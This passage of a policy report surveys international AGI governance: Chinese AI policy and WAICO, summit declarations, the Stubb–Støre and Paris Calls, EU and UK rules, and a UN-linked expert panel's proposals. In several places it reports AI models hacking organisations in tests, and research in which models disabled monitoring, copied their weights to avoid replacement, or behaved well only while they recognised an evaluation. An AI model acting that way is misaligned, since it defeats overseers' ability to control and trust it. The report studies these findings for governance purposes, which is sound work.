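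The Party's recommendations for the current five-year plan (2026 to 2030), published in October 2025, called for breakthroughs in AI's basic theory and core technologies, full implementation of AI Plus and a leading position in industrial applications. They support research that AGI might require, but they do not set AGI as a goal. Xi mentioned both the plan and AI Plus when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. He also asked how to get along with "thinking machines", but the full text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), does not mention AGI.

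### Several routes to AGI, or industry first?

William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have made the best-documented case that China is seeking AGI. *China's Cognitive AI Research* (2023) assessed Chinese scientific papers and concluded that the research supported China's public claim to be working towards AGI. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (2025) reported that leading Chinese scientists doubt that language models alone can achieve it. State-backed institutes are therefore also trying brain-inspired and embodied AI, so Americans who follow only chatbots could miss the effort.

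*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas and colleagues, 2025) describes one such effort, in which Wuhan serves as a testing ground for embodied AI in factories, commerce and public administration, where systems can learn from the real world. A warehouse robot, for example, might record how it handled thousands of unfamiliar objects, and engineers could use the records to train a more general system. The warehouse would save on labour at once, and China might also get closer to AGI. If general intelligence requires physical experience, an industrial policy could lead to AGI even if officials cared only about output.

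The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which is named for its goal, was founded in 2020 with government support. Its director, Zhu Song-Chun, returned to China from the University of California, Los Angeles. In 2023, as a member of a national advisory body, he urged the government to give AGI the importance it once gave to "two bombs, one satellite", the programme that produced China's first nuclear weapons and satellite. His proposal resembles the American Commission's call for a new Manhattan Project, and it suggests that China had no such programme at the time, or at least none that he knew of.

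Scientific papers and institutes are good evidence of scientists' goals but weaker evidence of Xi's. Researchers in China, as elsewhere, have reason to present a modest experiment as a step towards AGI when they apply for a grant.

Other analysts think Beijing's main interest is economic. *Full Stack* (2025), by Kyle Chan and colleagues at RAND, describes an industrial policy that supports everything from chips and electricity to finished applications. Eric Schmidt had led the American commission that called for victory over China in AI. In August 2025, he and Selina Xu wrote in the New York Times that Silicon Valley was too preoccupied with AGI, while China concentrated on using the technology it had.

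Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, has said that his company aims for AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that his company's eventual goal was superintelligence. But the Chinese government has not adopted these goals as national targets, just as Trump has not adopted those of the American laboratories.

A grant for robotics or a speech praising innovation is consistent with both readings. The following kinds of evidence would better distinguish them.

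| Evidence | If AGI comes first | If industry comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and electricity | A few laboratories get most of the supply for very large training runs | Many cities and companies get a share, largely to run finished models |
| Official targets | Abilities, such as doing scientific research without help | Adoption, such as the share of people or factories using AI |
| State money | Long commitments to laboratories with nothing to sell | Subsidies and purchases tied to products |
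| Openness | The state keeps the best models secret | Companies go on publishing models for others to use |

The official targets clearly support the second reading. State spending is less clear evidence, but the publicly known sums are small for a crash programme. A national AI fund created in January 2025 had about 60 billion yuan, while Alibaba alone planned to spend at least 380 billion yuan over three years on cloud computing and AI. Cities and state-owned companies also spend money beyond the national fund.

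Xi again encouraged open-source AI in July 2026. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, that would not prove the state had begun a secret race. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China points out that training costs are giving companies a commercial reason to keep their models closed. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies adds that any restrictions might come from a fear of leaking technology.

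The allocation of chips would be the most telling evidence, but it is the hardest to see from outside and hard to interpret while American export controls keep chips scarce. Beijing's officials called their need for computing power "urgent" in 2023. A government that badly wanted AGI but lacked the chips might promote applications and look for approaches that need less computing power, as China does now. A better test is what Beijing does when it can get more chips. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese regulators had told companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The order suggests that regulators put self-reliance ahead of maximizing computing power, although China gave up little because the chip was far from Nvidia's best.

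On balance, national policy fits the industry-first reading better, though Hannas and colleagues are right that the state supports serious research towards AGI. A secret programme is possible, but the public evidence doesn't support the American Commission's view that China is already racing to build AGI.

### What do Chinese military writers expect?

Chinese strategists write much more about "intelligentised warfare" than about AGI. The term means war in which AI is used throughout weapons, logistics and command. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), Elsa Kania described a Chinese officer's prediction that combat would eventually become too fast for human minds to follow. AI could make combat that fast without being generally intelligent.

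The military's official newspaper, PLA Daily, has also carried essays on how AGI might change war. They show that officers are allowed to discuss the subject, but the essays usually express their authors' own views, so official texts deserve more weight. The government's 2019 defence white paper said that intelligent warfare was on the horizon, and in 2022 Xi told the Party congress to speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces. Neither the white paper nor Xi's speech set AGI as a military goal.

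In the professional journals, many authors worry about more ordinary problems. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of articles by Chinese military and defence-industry experts and found widespread concern about poor data, inadequate networks and AI systems that commanders couldn't trust. Articles that complain about shortcomings may be meant to win larger budgets, so they aren't neutral evidence either.

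Reuters reported in 2024 that Chinese researchers, including some from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Meta's open Llama model to gather and process military intelligence. They did not need their own programme to build a general model. If a Chinese company built AGI, the army could probably obtain it in much the same way, so the lack of a military AGI plan is only slightly reassuring.

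### What "controllable" means

Chinese officials have long said that AI must be "controllable". Arcesati warns that the word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A bank might call a Chinese model controllable because no American supplier could withdraw it, even if nobody knew how to stop it from pursuing the wrong goal. The word alone therefore does not show that officials fear what AI researchers call loss of control.

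In his July 2026 speech, Xi said more specifically that AI must be "always under human control" and that governments should keep refining measures to "forestall loss of control". Arcesati knows of no earlier time when he mentioned loss of control as a danger specific to AI, although in January he had raised it about future technologies in general. She still thinks it is unclear whether China's leaders share the worry that an AI system might develop its own goals. The day before the speech, the Party's leading theoretical journal published an essay in which human control also included preserving people's judgment and power.

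Chinese technical experts had been blunter almost two years before Xi's speech. In September 2024 a government-backed standards committee warned, in a voluntary framework for AI safety, that future systems might acquire outside resources, copy themselves and try to seize control from people, a danger that many researchers associate with AGI.

Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group suggests that safety has become a higher priority because Chinese models are approaching the frontier. When they lagged, officials could leave such dangers for others to deal with. But she notes that China still places only modest requirements on the underlying models and focuses on how companies use them. Schaefer expects stricter testing before release, which would be stronger evidence of concern than speeches.

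### The Action Plan and a new organisation

China also wants to shape the international rules. Its premier, Li Qiang, attended the World AI Conference on 26 July 2025, three days after Trump's advisers published their own plan, and the organisers released a Global AI Governance Action Plan. The plan, published by Xinhua as *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes AI as an "international public good". Much of it concerns infrastructure, data, standards and help for developing countries. It also recommends assessing risks, testing systems and sharing information about threats. The plan is not binding and doesn't specify a level of AI ability at which developers should stop.

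Li proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the same conference, according to Fudan University. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body. It follows the principles of the UN Charter but operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026). A Council of members will make decisions and a Secretariat will carry them out.

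In *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists 37 WAICO members as of August. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Iran, but no member of the G7 or the European Union. SESEC repeats a Chinese estimate that the members cover nearly half of the world's population and territory, but their populations add up to only about two fifths of the world's.

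The organisation has three priorities: training and technology for developing countries, matching those who need AI with those who can supply it, and support for the UN's work. Xi said China would also offer 5,000 training places over five years. Such help may appeal to governments that can't afford the best American models, and Schaefer sees it as a way to get them using Chinese technology. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* likewise argues that WAICO could influence how countries use AI without having formal authority over them.

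WAICO is still being set up. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify it, that WAICO now had 38 founding members and that work to make it operational was continuing, according to the business news service Yicai (2026). Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month, according to the state broadcaster's site Vesti.ru. The Russian business site Klerk.ru gives 26 November as the effective date of both the agreement and Russia's decree, so it is unclear whether the agreement is in force. Iranian officials have already proposed a department for AI ethics at a meeting in Beijing that Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* calls WAICO's first summit.

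The founding agreement mentions safety, but none of the three priorities involves inspecting laboratories or limiting the training of powerful models. WAICO could spread Chinese AI through much of the developing world without telling its members whether a laboratory in Beijing was close to AGI.

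## What do other governments want?

Most frontier laboratories are in the United States or China, and no other government can order them to stop training a model. Between them, other governments are regulating what companies sell on their territory, testing models that companies agree to share, building their own models and negotiating common rules. They disagree about whether to worry more about humans losing control of AI or about a few companies controlling it.

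### From Seoul to New Delhi

Bletchley was the first in a series of summits. At the second, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union went further than the Bletchley Declaration. They wrote that severe risks could come from a model able to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also agreed to work out thresholds for such risks. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu, promised to set their own risk limits and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks within those limits. China had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but did not sign the ministers' statement.

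Safety became one subject among many at the next summit, which the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted in Paris in February 2025. In the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), governments gave priority to matters such as the digital divide, market concentration and the environment. They praised the earlier summits' work on safety but did not set the thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul. About 60 states signed, including China and India. The Élysée's *AI Action Summit Declaration* also lists the Vatican and the AI company Hugging Face among the signatories.

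The United States and Britain did not sign the declaration, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). A spokesperson for Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, said only that the country would join initiatives in its national interest, Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported. His government later complained that the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. By contrast, JD Vance, the American vice president, had told the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry.

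In *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action*, Reporters Without Borders welcomed the Paris declaration's mention of threats to reliable information, which the 2024 declaration had left out, but wanted firmer commitments.

India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and named it the AI Impact Summit. More than 80 countries, this time including the United States and Britain, endorsed a declaration on skills, access to computing power, energy use and economic growth. The declaration treated security mainly as a condition of public trust and relied on voluntary measures, which probably made it easier for the United States to sign.

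Attention to extreme risk peaked in Seoul and declined at the next two summits, although models became much more capable over the same period. The declarations depended heavily on what the host cared about and how many governments it wanted to include. Extreme risk returned to joint statements in September 2026, after AI systems had broken into real companies.

### The Stubb–Støre Call

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, explained his concern about AI in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), arguing that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models hacked other organisations during tests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, and the heads of several AI companies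 had called for slower development.

On 21 September 2026, Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a one-page statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which is available on the Finnish president's website. Its central principle is that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". The statement does not mention AGI or superintelligence, but its signatories cite the incidents and warn that AI development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks.

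They say companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to assess the risks. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. UN member states should "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

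The leaders described only the testing as mandatory, and making it so would require national laws or a treaty. Their statement creates no agency and sets no technical thresholds, as reported in Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The Agency's inspectors can measure a stock of uranium under agreements that states have accepted. A trained model is a file that someone can copy in minutes, so inspectors would probably have to monitor chips and training runs instead. If they learned that a laboratory in California had a model able to do most of the work of improving itself, and that ability were one of the thresholds, the institution would convene its members. The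 leaders left open what the members could do next, and the United States might not be among them.

The first signatories were 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. By the next day, 21 countries had signed, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The United States and China did not join. Mesazhi's *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global* also lists India, South Korea, Japan, Britain and France as absent at the launch.

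Without the United States and China, the signatories have no authority over most of the laboratories that worry them. They have some leverage, because AI companies want customers in their countries. The Netherlands is also home to ASML, the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. But the leaders did not threaten to use either advantage or explicitly ask for a slowdown. Støre came closest in a separate release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), where he said that the most advanced models should develop only at a pace that lets people keep control.

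Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, was one of the critics who wanted more. He said in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that politicians were losing control of companies, not of a technology. He argued that a global agreement would take years, while the EU and the United States could already enforce European AI law and the laws against hacking. He thought prison sentences or fines in the billions would soon end the recklessness. This is a good argument for enforcing existing laws now, but enforcement is less convincing as a substitute for an agreement, because American prosecutors would have to bring many of the cases and their government wants to encourage the industry.

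*World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) also asked for national action. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. He wanted every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, halt work on self-improving AI, and bar companies that failed basic safety requirements from its market. A medium-sized country could enforce the market ban by itself, but it would lose access to the models it excluded.

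### The Paris Call

Macron held a video conference on 9 November with about 50 participants, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. It ended with a second statement, the Paris Call. dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands as the first states to sign. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part in the conference but were not on that list.

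Unlike the leaders in September, Macron also got companies to sign. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed. The declaration, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada in *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), opens with the benefits of AI that is "widely available to all". Its commitments, listed in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), are more detailed than the September ones.

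| Matter | Stubb–Støre Call | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Mandatory before deployment, with independent evaluation | A common framework covering malicious use and loss of control; non-sensitive results go into a public repository |
| Incidents | Shared reporting of serious ones | Early warnings and reports, plus confidential channels for whistleblowers |
| Interrupting a model | Not mentioned | Developers promise to set up mechanisms for it |
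| Liability | Not mentioned | Governments promise to clarify it for large-scale harm, including harm across borders |
| International body | UN members should explore an institution | Signatories will study a mechanism for cooperation |

The public repository could be useful even without a treaty. At present, one company may report how often its model hid a mistake and another how often its model refused a dangerous request, so nobody can compare the two. Standard formats would make comparison possible. But the signatories need not publish results they consider sensitive, and the more worrying a result is, the more likely they are to consider it sensitive.

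According to Stanciuc, the French AI safety group CeSIA said the Paris Call has no means of enforcement. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the Élysée's announcement contained no timetable or sanctions.

In a later video message to a UN-backed summit in Barbados, Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Call, dpa-AFX reported. He argued that accepting its principles should be a condition of access to markets. That would give companies a strong reason to sign, but France could not impose it alone, because the EU makes most of the rules for selling AI in its single market. No EU official was on the Élysée's list of participants in November.

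### The EU, Britain and France

The EU has already made some of these requests binding. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also have a model withdrawn from the market.

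The model in the earlier example, trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, would therefore fall under these rules in Europe, whether or not it counts as AGI. Companies can show that they comply by following an official code of practice, which includes loss of control among the risks to assess. But the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market. It would probably not cover a laboratory in California that used a model only for its own research, even though such a laboratory is probably where an AI system would first improve itself.

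The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, has also made one of the boldest official forecasts. In May 2025 she told a conference on the EU budget that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 but now expected it in 2026. When critics asked for evidence, the Commission cited, among other things, statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia, who all profit from high expectations. The phrase "approach human reasoning" is also too vague to check. The AI Act does not depend on the forecast, because its duties apply from a set amount of computing.

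Britain has no comparable law. Its main contribution is the AI Security Institute, a government body whose scientists test frontier models, usually before release and with the developers' agreement. The government founded it as the AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit and renamed it in February 2025 to stress crime and national security. Its staff can find dangers that a company missed, but they cannot forbid a release. At Macron's meeting, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the Institute's expertise to other countries, according to Libnanews.

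Burnham also wants global principles and standards for AI during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. Infocom reports that he has asked for a single set of rules to give governments the transparency and access they need to prepare. The G20 includes the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Korea, all of which were missing from the first lists of both Calls. The group works by consensus, and Trump has rejected global control of AI, so Burnham may have to choose between weak standards that every member accepts and strong ones that only some accept. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, pointed towards the weaker option at Macron's meeting, stressing that states could oversee models in different ways.

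France wants better oversight and a model of its own. At the General Assembly in September, Macron proposed that countries jointly invest in and share an advanced open-source model, so that none had to become a vassal of a great power, according to Infocom. According to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026), he acknowledged that a race to develop frontier models was under way and said France intended to take part. He also wanted public bodies to be able to audit models without depending on "a handful of private actors".

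The *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) had already argued for a similar project, which countries it calls "bridge powers" might join. They could attract leading researchers home, pool specialised data and share the cost of pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. They would concentrate on promising methods that need less computing, so that they don't have to match the superpowers' spending. They might also compete on reliability, because banks and hospitals will pay for systems they can trust.

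A project like this would make its members less dependent on American and Chinese suppliers, but it would also add another competitor to the race, and it fits awkwardly with the Paris Call. A company can interrupt a model that runs on its own servers, but once it publishes the weights, it cannot switch off the copies that other people have downloaded. Keeping the weights among Macron's partners would reduce the problem, though every member would still have to protect its copy from theft. The proposal is safest while the shared model is well behind the frontier, but a model that far behind would also do the least for its members' independence.

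### Power, access and inequality

For many governments, their lack of control over the companies that sell AI is a more immediate problem than the risk of losing control to a machine. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, told the General Assembly in September that a handful of companies were promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" and bypassing the UN, according to Global Times. He called for regulating both AI and the large technology companies. The prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, said that the horse had "already bolted from the stables" and that only governments willing to legislate could rein in the concentration of power, dpa-AFX reported.

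South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, spoke more about who would benefit from AI. He warned that it would deepen inequality unless countries prepared for it, and promised a global AI hub where international organisations, development banks, companies and universities would apply AI to problems such as health and food security. India has pursued a similar aim at home by subsidising computing power for researchers and small companies.

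These governments can worry about depending on foreign AI without believing that AGI is near. If a country's hospitals came to rely on a foreign model to read scans, the supplier could triple its price, or the supplier's government could cut off access during a trade dispute. Both could happen with today's technology. AGI would make such dependence worse, because the same supplier might then provide much of the country's skilled labour too.

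Someone worried mainly about loss of control could answer that fair access is worth little if the technology causes a catastrophe. But a government with crowded hospitals may reasonably give more weight to harm it can already see than to a danger whose probability nobody knows. The two concerns can also lead to conflicting policies. Expensive compulsory tests might leave the market to the few companies that can afford them. Cheap open models would spread the benefits, but also the ability to misuse the models.

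Governments usually want both access to AI and safety. Kenya and South Africa signed the Stubb–Støre Call, in which the leaders asked for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access" to AI's benefits. Since January 2026, South Korean law has put safety duties on developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Independent evaluation could serve both aims, since Kenyan experts examining an American model might find a dangerous ability as well as poor results in Swahili.

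Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, also told the summit in Barbados that AI should spread faster in the global South, according to dpa-AFX. But if it spread mainly through purchases from Microsoft and its rivals, wider access would increase the concentration of power that Lula and Mottley complained about, which makes access hard to agree on.

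## What did the panel convened by former General Assembly presidents propose?

In *Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a report published on 28 May 2025, nine experts urged the General Assembly to hold a special session on AGI. This was sixteen months before Stubb and Støre asked UN members to explore a new institution for AI. The report is the most explicit document on AGI from a group with ties to the UN, but the UN did not write it and member states have not voted on it.

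### A council without a seat

The UNCPGA is a council of people who each served a one-year term as president of the General Assembly. The futurist David Wood compared it to Britain's House of Lords in a blog post, dw2's *Governance of the transition to AGI* (2025), although the Lords can delay a law and the Council cannot. In April 2025 the Council met in Bratislava and adopted a declaration. The declaration has an official UN document number only because Slovakia asked the UN to circulate it, in the United Nations' *Letter dated 22 April 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i* (2025). The former presidents said they hoped the Council would become a permanent observer at the Assembly, which would let it attend meetings but not vote.

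In their report, nine experts advised a council of former officials, which passed the advice to the General Assembly's president. Many readers, however, heard of the report through headlines that attributed the warning to the UN itself, such as NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action*. *UN Flags Risks Of Advancing Human-Like AI, Calls For Urgent Action* (Oneindia) described the report as a cautionary statement by the United Nations, and Radiance News' *UN Sounds Alarm as AI Nears Human-Like Intelligence* (2025) credited the appeal to "the UN's top leadership".

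### How Glenn's campaign became a panel

The idea came largely from the Millennium Project, a Washington nonprofit that studies the future and is run by Jerome Glenn. Its 2023 study drew on interviews and "collected insights" from 55 AI experts, according to the project's announcement, *Global cooperation urgently needed to govern risks of advanced AI* (2023). The experts addressed 22 questions and included Sam Altman, Bill Gates and Elon Musk, Glenn writes in the Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). In a second phase, participants from 47 countries assessed 40 possible regulations and five models of global governance. *UN General Assembly President Requested to Convene Special Session* (Angelica, 2024) reports that the model they thought most likely to work combined human and AI decision-making and gave a role to many kinds of organisation.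 These studies are useful collections of ideas, but they do not test whether any of the models would work.

In September 2024 the Project and two partner organisations sent the Assembly's incoming president an open letter with 230 signatures. Angelica, who advises the Project, reported that the three organisations wanted willing states to draft a convention with separate parts for narrow AI and AGI. Weeks later the UNCPGA invited Glenn to speak in Seoul, where it called for an expert panel on AGI. Glenn wrote in *Mini Trip Report Korea* (2024) that the panel's statement "would lead to a special session" and that he had been asked to help shape it. He became the panel's chair.

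The panel's terms of reference set out much of its conclusion before it began work in January 2025. The terms, which dw2 quotes, instructed members to "stress the urgency of addressing AGI issues as soon as possible". They also described a special session as probably the fastest and most cost-effective way to start a global conversation. The panel would have departed from its instructions if it had found AGI remote or a special session premature. Its unanimity is therefore weak evidence that AGI is near, and its arguments have to be judged on their merits.

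Millennium Project branches have translated the report into several languages. Most of what follows comes from the biographies in the Dutch edition, UNCPGA's *Governance van de overgang naar kunstmatige algemene intelligentie (AGI)* (2025).

| Member | Field and post | Relevant ties |
|---|---|---|
| Jerome Glenn, United States (chair) | Futurist, head of the Millennium Project | Had already campaigned for a special session |
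| Renan Araujo, Brazil | Lawyer, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Formerly worked with Rethink Priorities and the Institute for Law & AI |
| Yoshua Bengio, Canada | Computer scientist, University of Montreal | Chairs the International AI Safety Report, which 30 countries commissioned |
| Joon Ho Kwak, South Korea | Technical adviser, Korean AI Safety Institute | Helped to develop OECD guidance on trustworthy AI |
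| Lan Xue, China | Scholar of AI governance, Tsinghua University | Chairs a national expert committee and advises China's AI safety institute |
| Stuart Russell, Britain and United States | Computer scientist, University of California, Berkeley | Co-chairs an OECD expert group on AI futures |
| Jaan Tallinn, Estonia | Investor, co-creator of Skype | Early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic; co-founder of the Future of Life Institute |
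| Mariana Todorova, Bulgaria | Futurist and former member of parliament | Heads the Millennium Project's Bulgarian branch |
| José Jaime Villalobos, Costa Rica | International lawyer | Works for the Future of Life Institute |

None of the biographies lists a job at a company building frontier models. Tallinn had the clearest financial interest. His biography lists him as a founder of DeepMind, although he was an early investor, and omits that he led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. He has also spent years funding work on the dangers of AI, so it is hard to say how his investments would have influenced him. The choice of members was a more obvious source of bias. Two came from the Millennium Project and two from the Future of Life Institute, and the panel had no prominent sceptic, such as Narayanan, to argue that AGI was a distant or unhelpful idea.

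### When the panel expected AGI

All nine members agreed that AGI "might well be developed within this decade". They gave no probability, and the phrase could mean anything from perhaps 20% to 80%. *Future of AGI* (Glenn, 2025), a set of slides from June, changed the forecast to "within 5 Years".

The panel offered two main kinds of evidence, investment and the speed of technical progress. Companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on what the panel called the largest research effort in history. This spending shows that investors expect something valuable, but not that they will get AGI. On technical progress, the panel cited a study by METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks by how long they take skilled people. METR found that the length of tasks AI models could complete half of the time was doubling about every seven months. On that trend, if models could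 complete one-hour tasks in 2025, models in 2030 could complete tasks of about 380 hours, or more than two months of full-time work.

If anything, progress has since been faster. METR reported in "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026) that the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. But METR's tasks are mostly in software, where answers are fairly easy to check. The panel had defined AGI as matching people at *most* cognitive tasks, so the trend doesn't show when a model could run a school or negotiate a ceasefire.

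Surveys of researchers give later dates. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, cites a 2023 survey of nearly 3,000 researchers that put the chance of "high-level machine intelligence" at 25% by the early 2030s and 50% by 2047. The survey defined this as machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That is a much stricter test than the panel's, so the dates differ partly because the definitions do. Centre for Future Generations' *The geopolitics of AGI* uses a definition closer to the panel's and describes AGI as plausible between 2030 and 2040, or earlier.

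A sceptic can fairly object to writing a treaty around a date this uncertain. The usual reply is that institutions take years to build. In a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), participants gave widely varying estimates but thought shorter forecasts strengthened the case for early planning. A council that Bengio co-chairs likewise complains, in a briefing paper listed on the World Economic Forum's *Network of Global Future Councils*, that uncertainty about timing keeps delaying action. A one-in-four chance of so large a change within a decade would justify cheap measures, such as paying people to watch for it. The case for detailed rules is weaker, because they might regulate the wrong technology for decades.

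### Risks and benefits

The panel's central distinction was between misuse by people and harm that an AGI might cause by itself. Current AI is dangerous mainly when someone uses it badly, the panel wrote, while an AGI could make and carry out a catastrophic plan of its own. It listed six outcomes to prevent:

- a loss of human control that nobody could reverse
- help for states or terrorists in making weapons of mass destruction
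- large cyberattacks on power, finance and health systems
- extreme concentration of power, with mass unemployment and possibly war over AGI
- threats to human survival
- the loss of AGI's benefits

The panel expected AGI to speed up medical research, raise productivity, help end poverty and tailor teaching to each child, but thought these benefits depended on global governance. It cited no evidence that AGI would cure cancer, so the benefits are less well supported than the risks.

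Some of the evidence for the risks is also weaker than the panel's wording suggests. The panel wrote of "self-preservation goals already observed in current frontier AIs". It relied on work by Apollo Research, which gave models a goal and let them discover that their operators planned to replace them or change their purpose. Some models then tried to disable their monitoring or copy what they took to be their own weights. This showed that models could scheme when a situation encouraged it, but not that they had a lasting wish to survive. The panel also claimed that national governments had warned of AGI systems seeking "to overpower humans", but the statements at Bletchley and Seoul were milder.

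The slides for Glenn's own talks include a claim with even weaker support, that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction from a failure to control AI. The figure appears to come from a 2022 survey in which only about 150 people answered that question.

### The special session and the observatory

The panel wanted the Assembly to start with a special session devoted solely to AGI. Under the UN Charter, the Secretary-General must call a special session if the Security Council or a majority of members, at present 97 of 193, request it. The Assembly's president cannot call one alone, which limits what letters to the president can achieve. The 2001 special session on HIV/AIDS is a useful precedent. Governments there agreed on targets and gave political support to a new global fund, though the resulting declaration was not binding. A session on AGI would need little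 from states beyond their votes and their diplomats' time, but it might produce little more than speeches.

The panel proposed a Global AGI Observatory to follow research and give member states "early warnings". Glenn described it as a permanent, independent body offering guidance in real time, according to South Asia Foresight Network's *A Race Against Time*. The panel wanted it to draw on the UN's Scientific Panel and on UNESCO's method for assessing how ready a country is for AI. Its purpose is closer to the World Health Organization's surveillance of disease outbreaks than to an annual scientific review.

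To give useful warnings, the observatory would need states to make companies report their internal models, much as disease surveillance needs doctors to report what they see. Suppose a company trains a model in March that can do most of its researchers' work, uses it only internally, and announces it in October. An observatory that relied on published papers and released products would learn of the model seven months late, and the company might by then have trained a successor. The most important reports would have to come from the United States and China.

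### Certification

The UNCPGA report's section on certifying "secure and trustworthy AGI" contains no proposal. It repeats an earlier paragraph about the need for governance structures. This looks like an editing mistake, and it also appears in the translation.

Glenn's slides describe an international system that would identify good practice and certify how developers build, protect and use AGI. Inspectors would verify that an AGI shared human values, stayed under control and did not deceive people. His examples also include national licences, which a UN authority would check, and a log of each user's activity, like an aircraft's flight recorder. Users would have to accept a "safety pause link" to a national authority, presumably so that officials could stop the AGI.

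Civil aviation has a somewhat similar system. An international organisation sets minimum standards, national authorities certify aircraft, and other countries generally recognise the certificates. But engineers know how to test a wing, while nobody has a reliable test for whether an AI system is honest. Part of the difficulty is that a model that recognises a test may behave well only until the test ends, so a certificate would be weak evidence of its honesty. One of the panel's footnotes cites Apollo's finding that Claude 3.7 often recognised when researchers were evaluating its alignment.

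Inspectors could begin with the items on Glenn's list that are easier to check, such as firewalls, physical security and staff vetting. A certificate for these would be valuable because it would make theft and sabotage harder, but it should not be called proof that the model is aligned.

### A convention and perhaps an agency

The panel's framework convention would follow the 1992 climate convention, in which states agreed on general aims and left harder commitments to later protocols. The panel's convention would set levels of risk, each with its own international response, and "red lines or tripwires" for development. A tripwire is an ability that triggers a precaution chosen in advance. For example, states might agree that a developer must stop and call in inspectors once its model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus.

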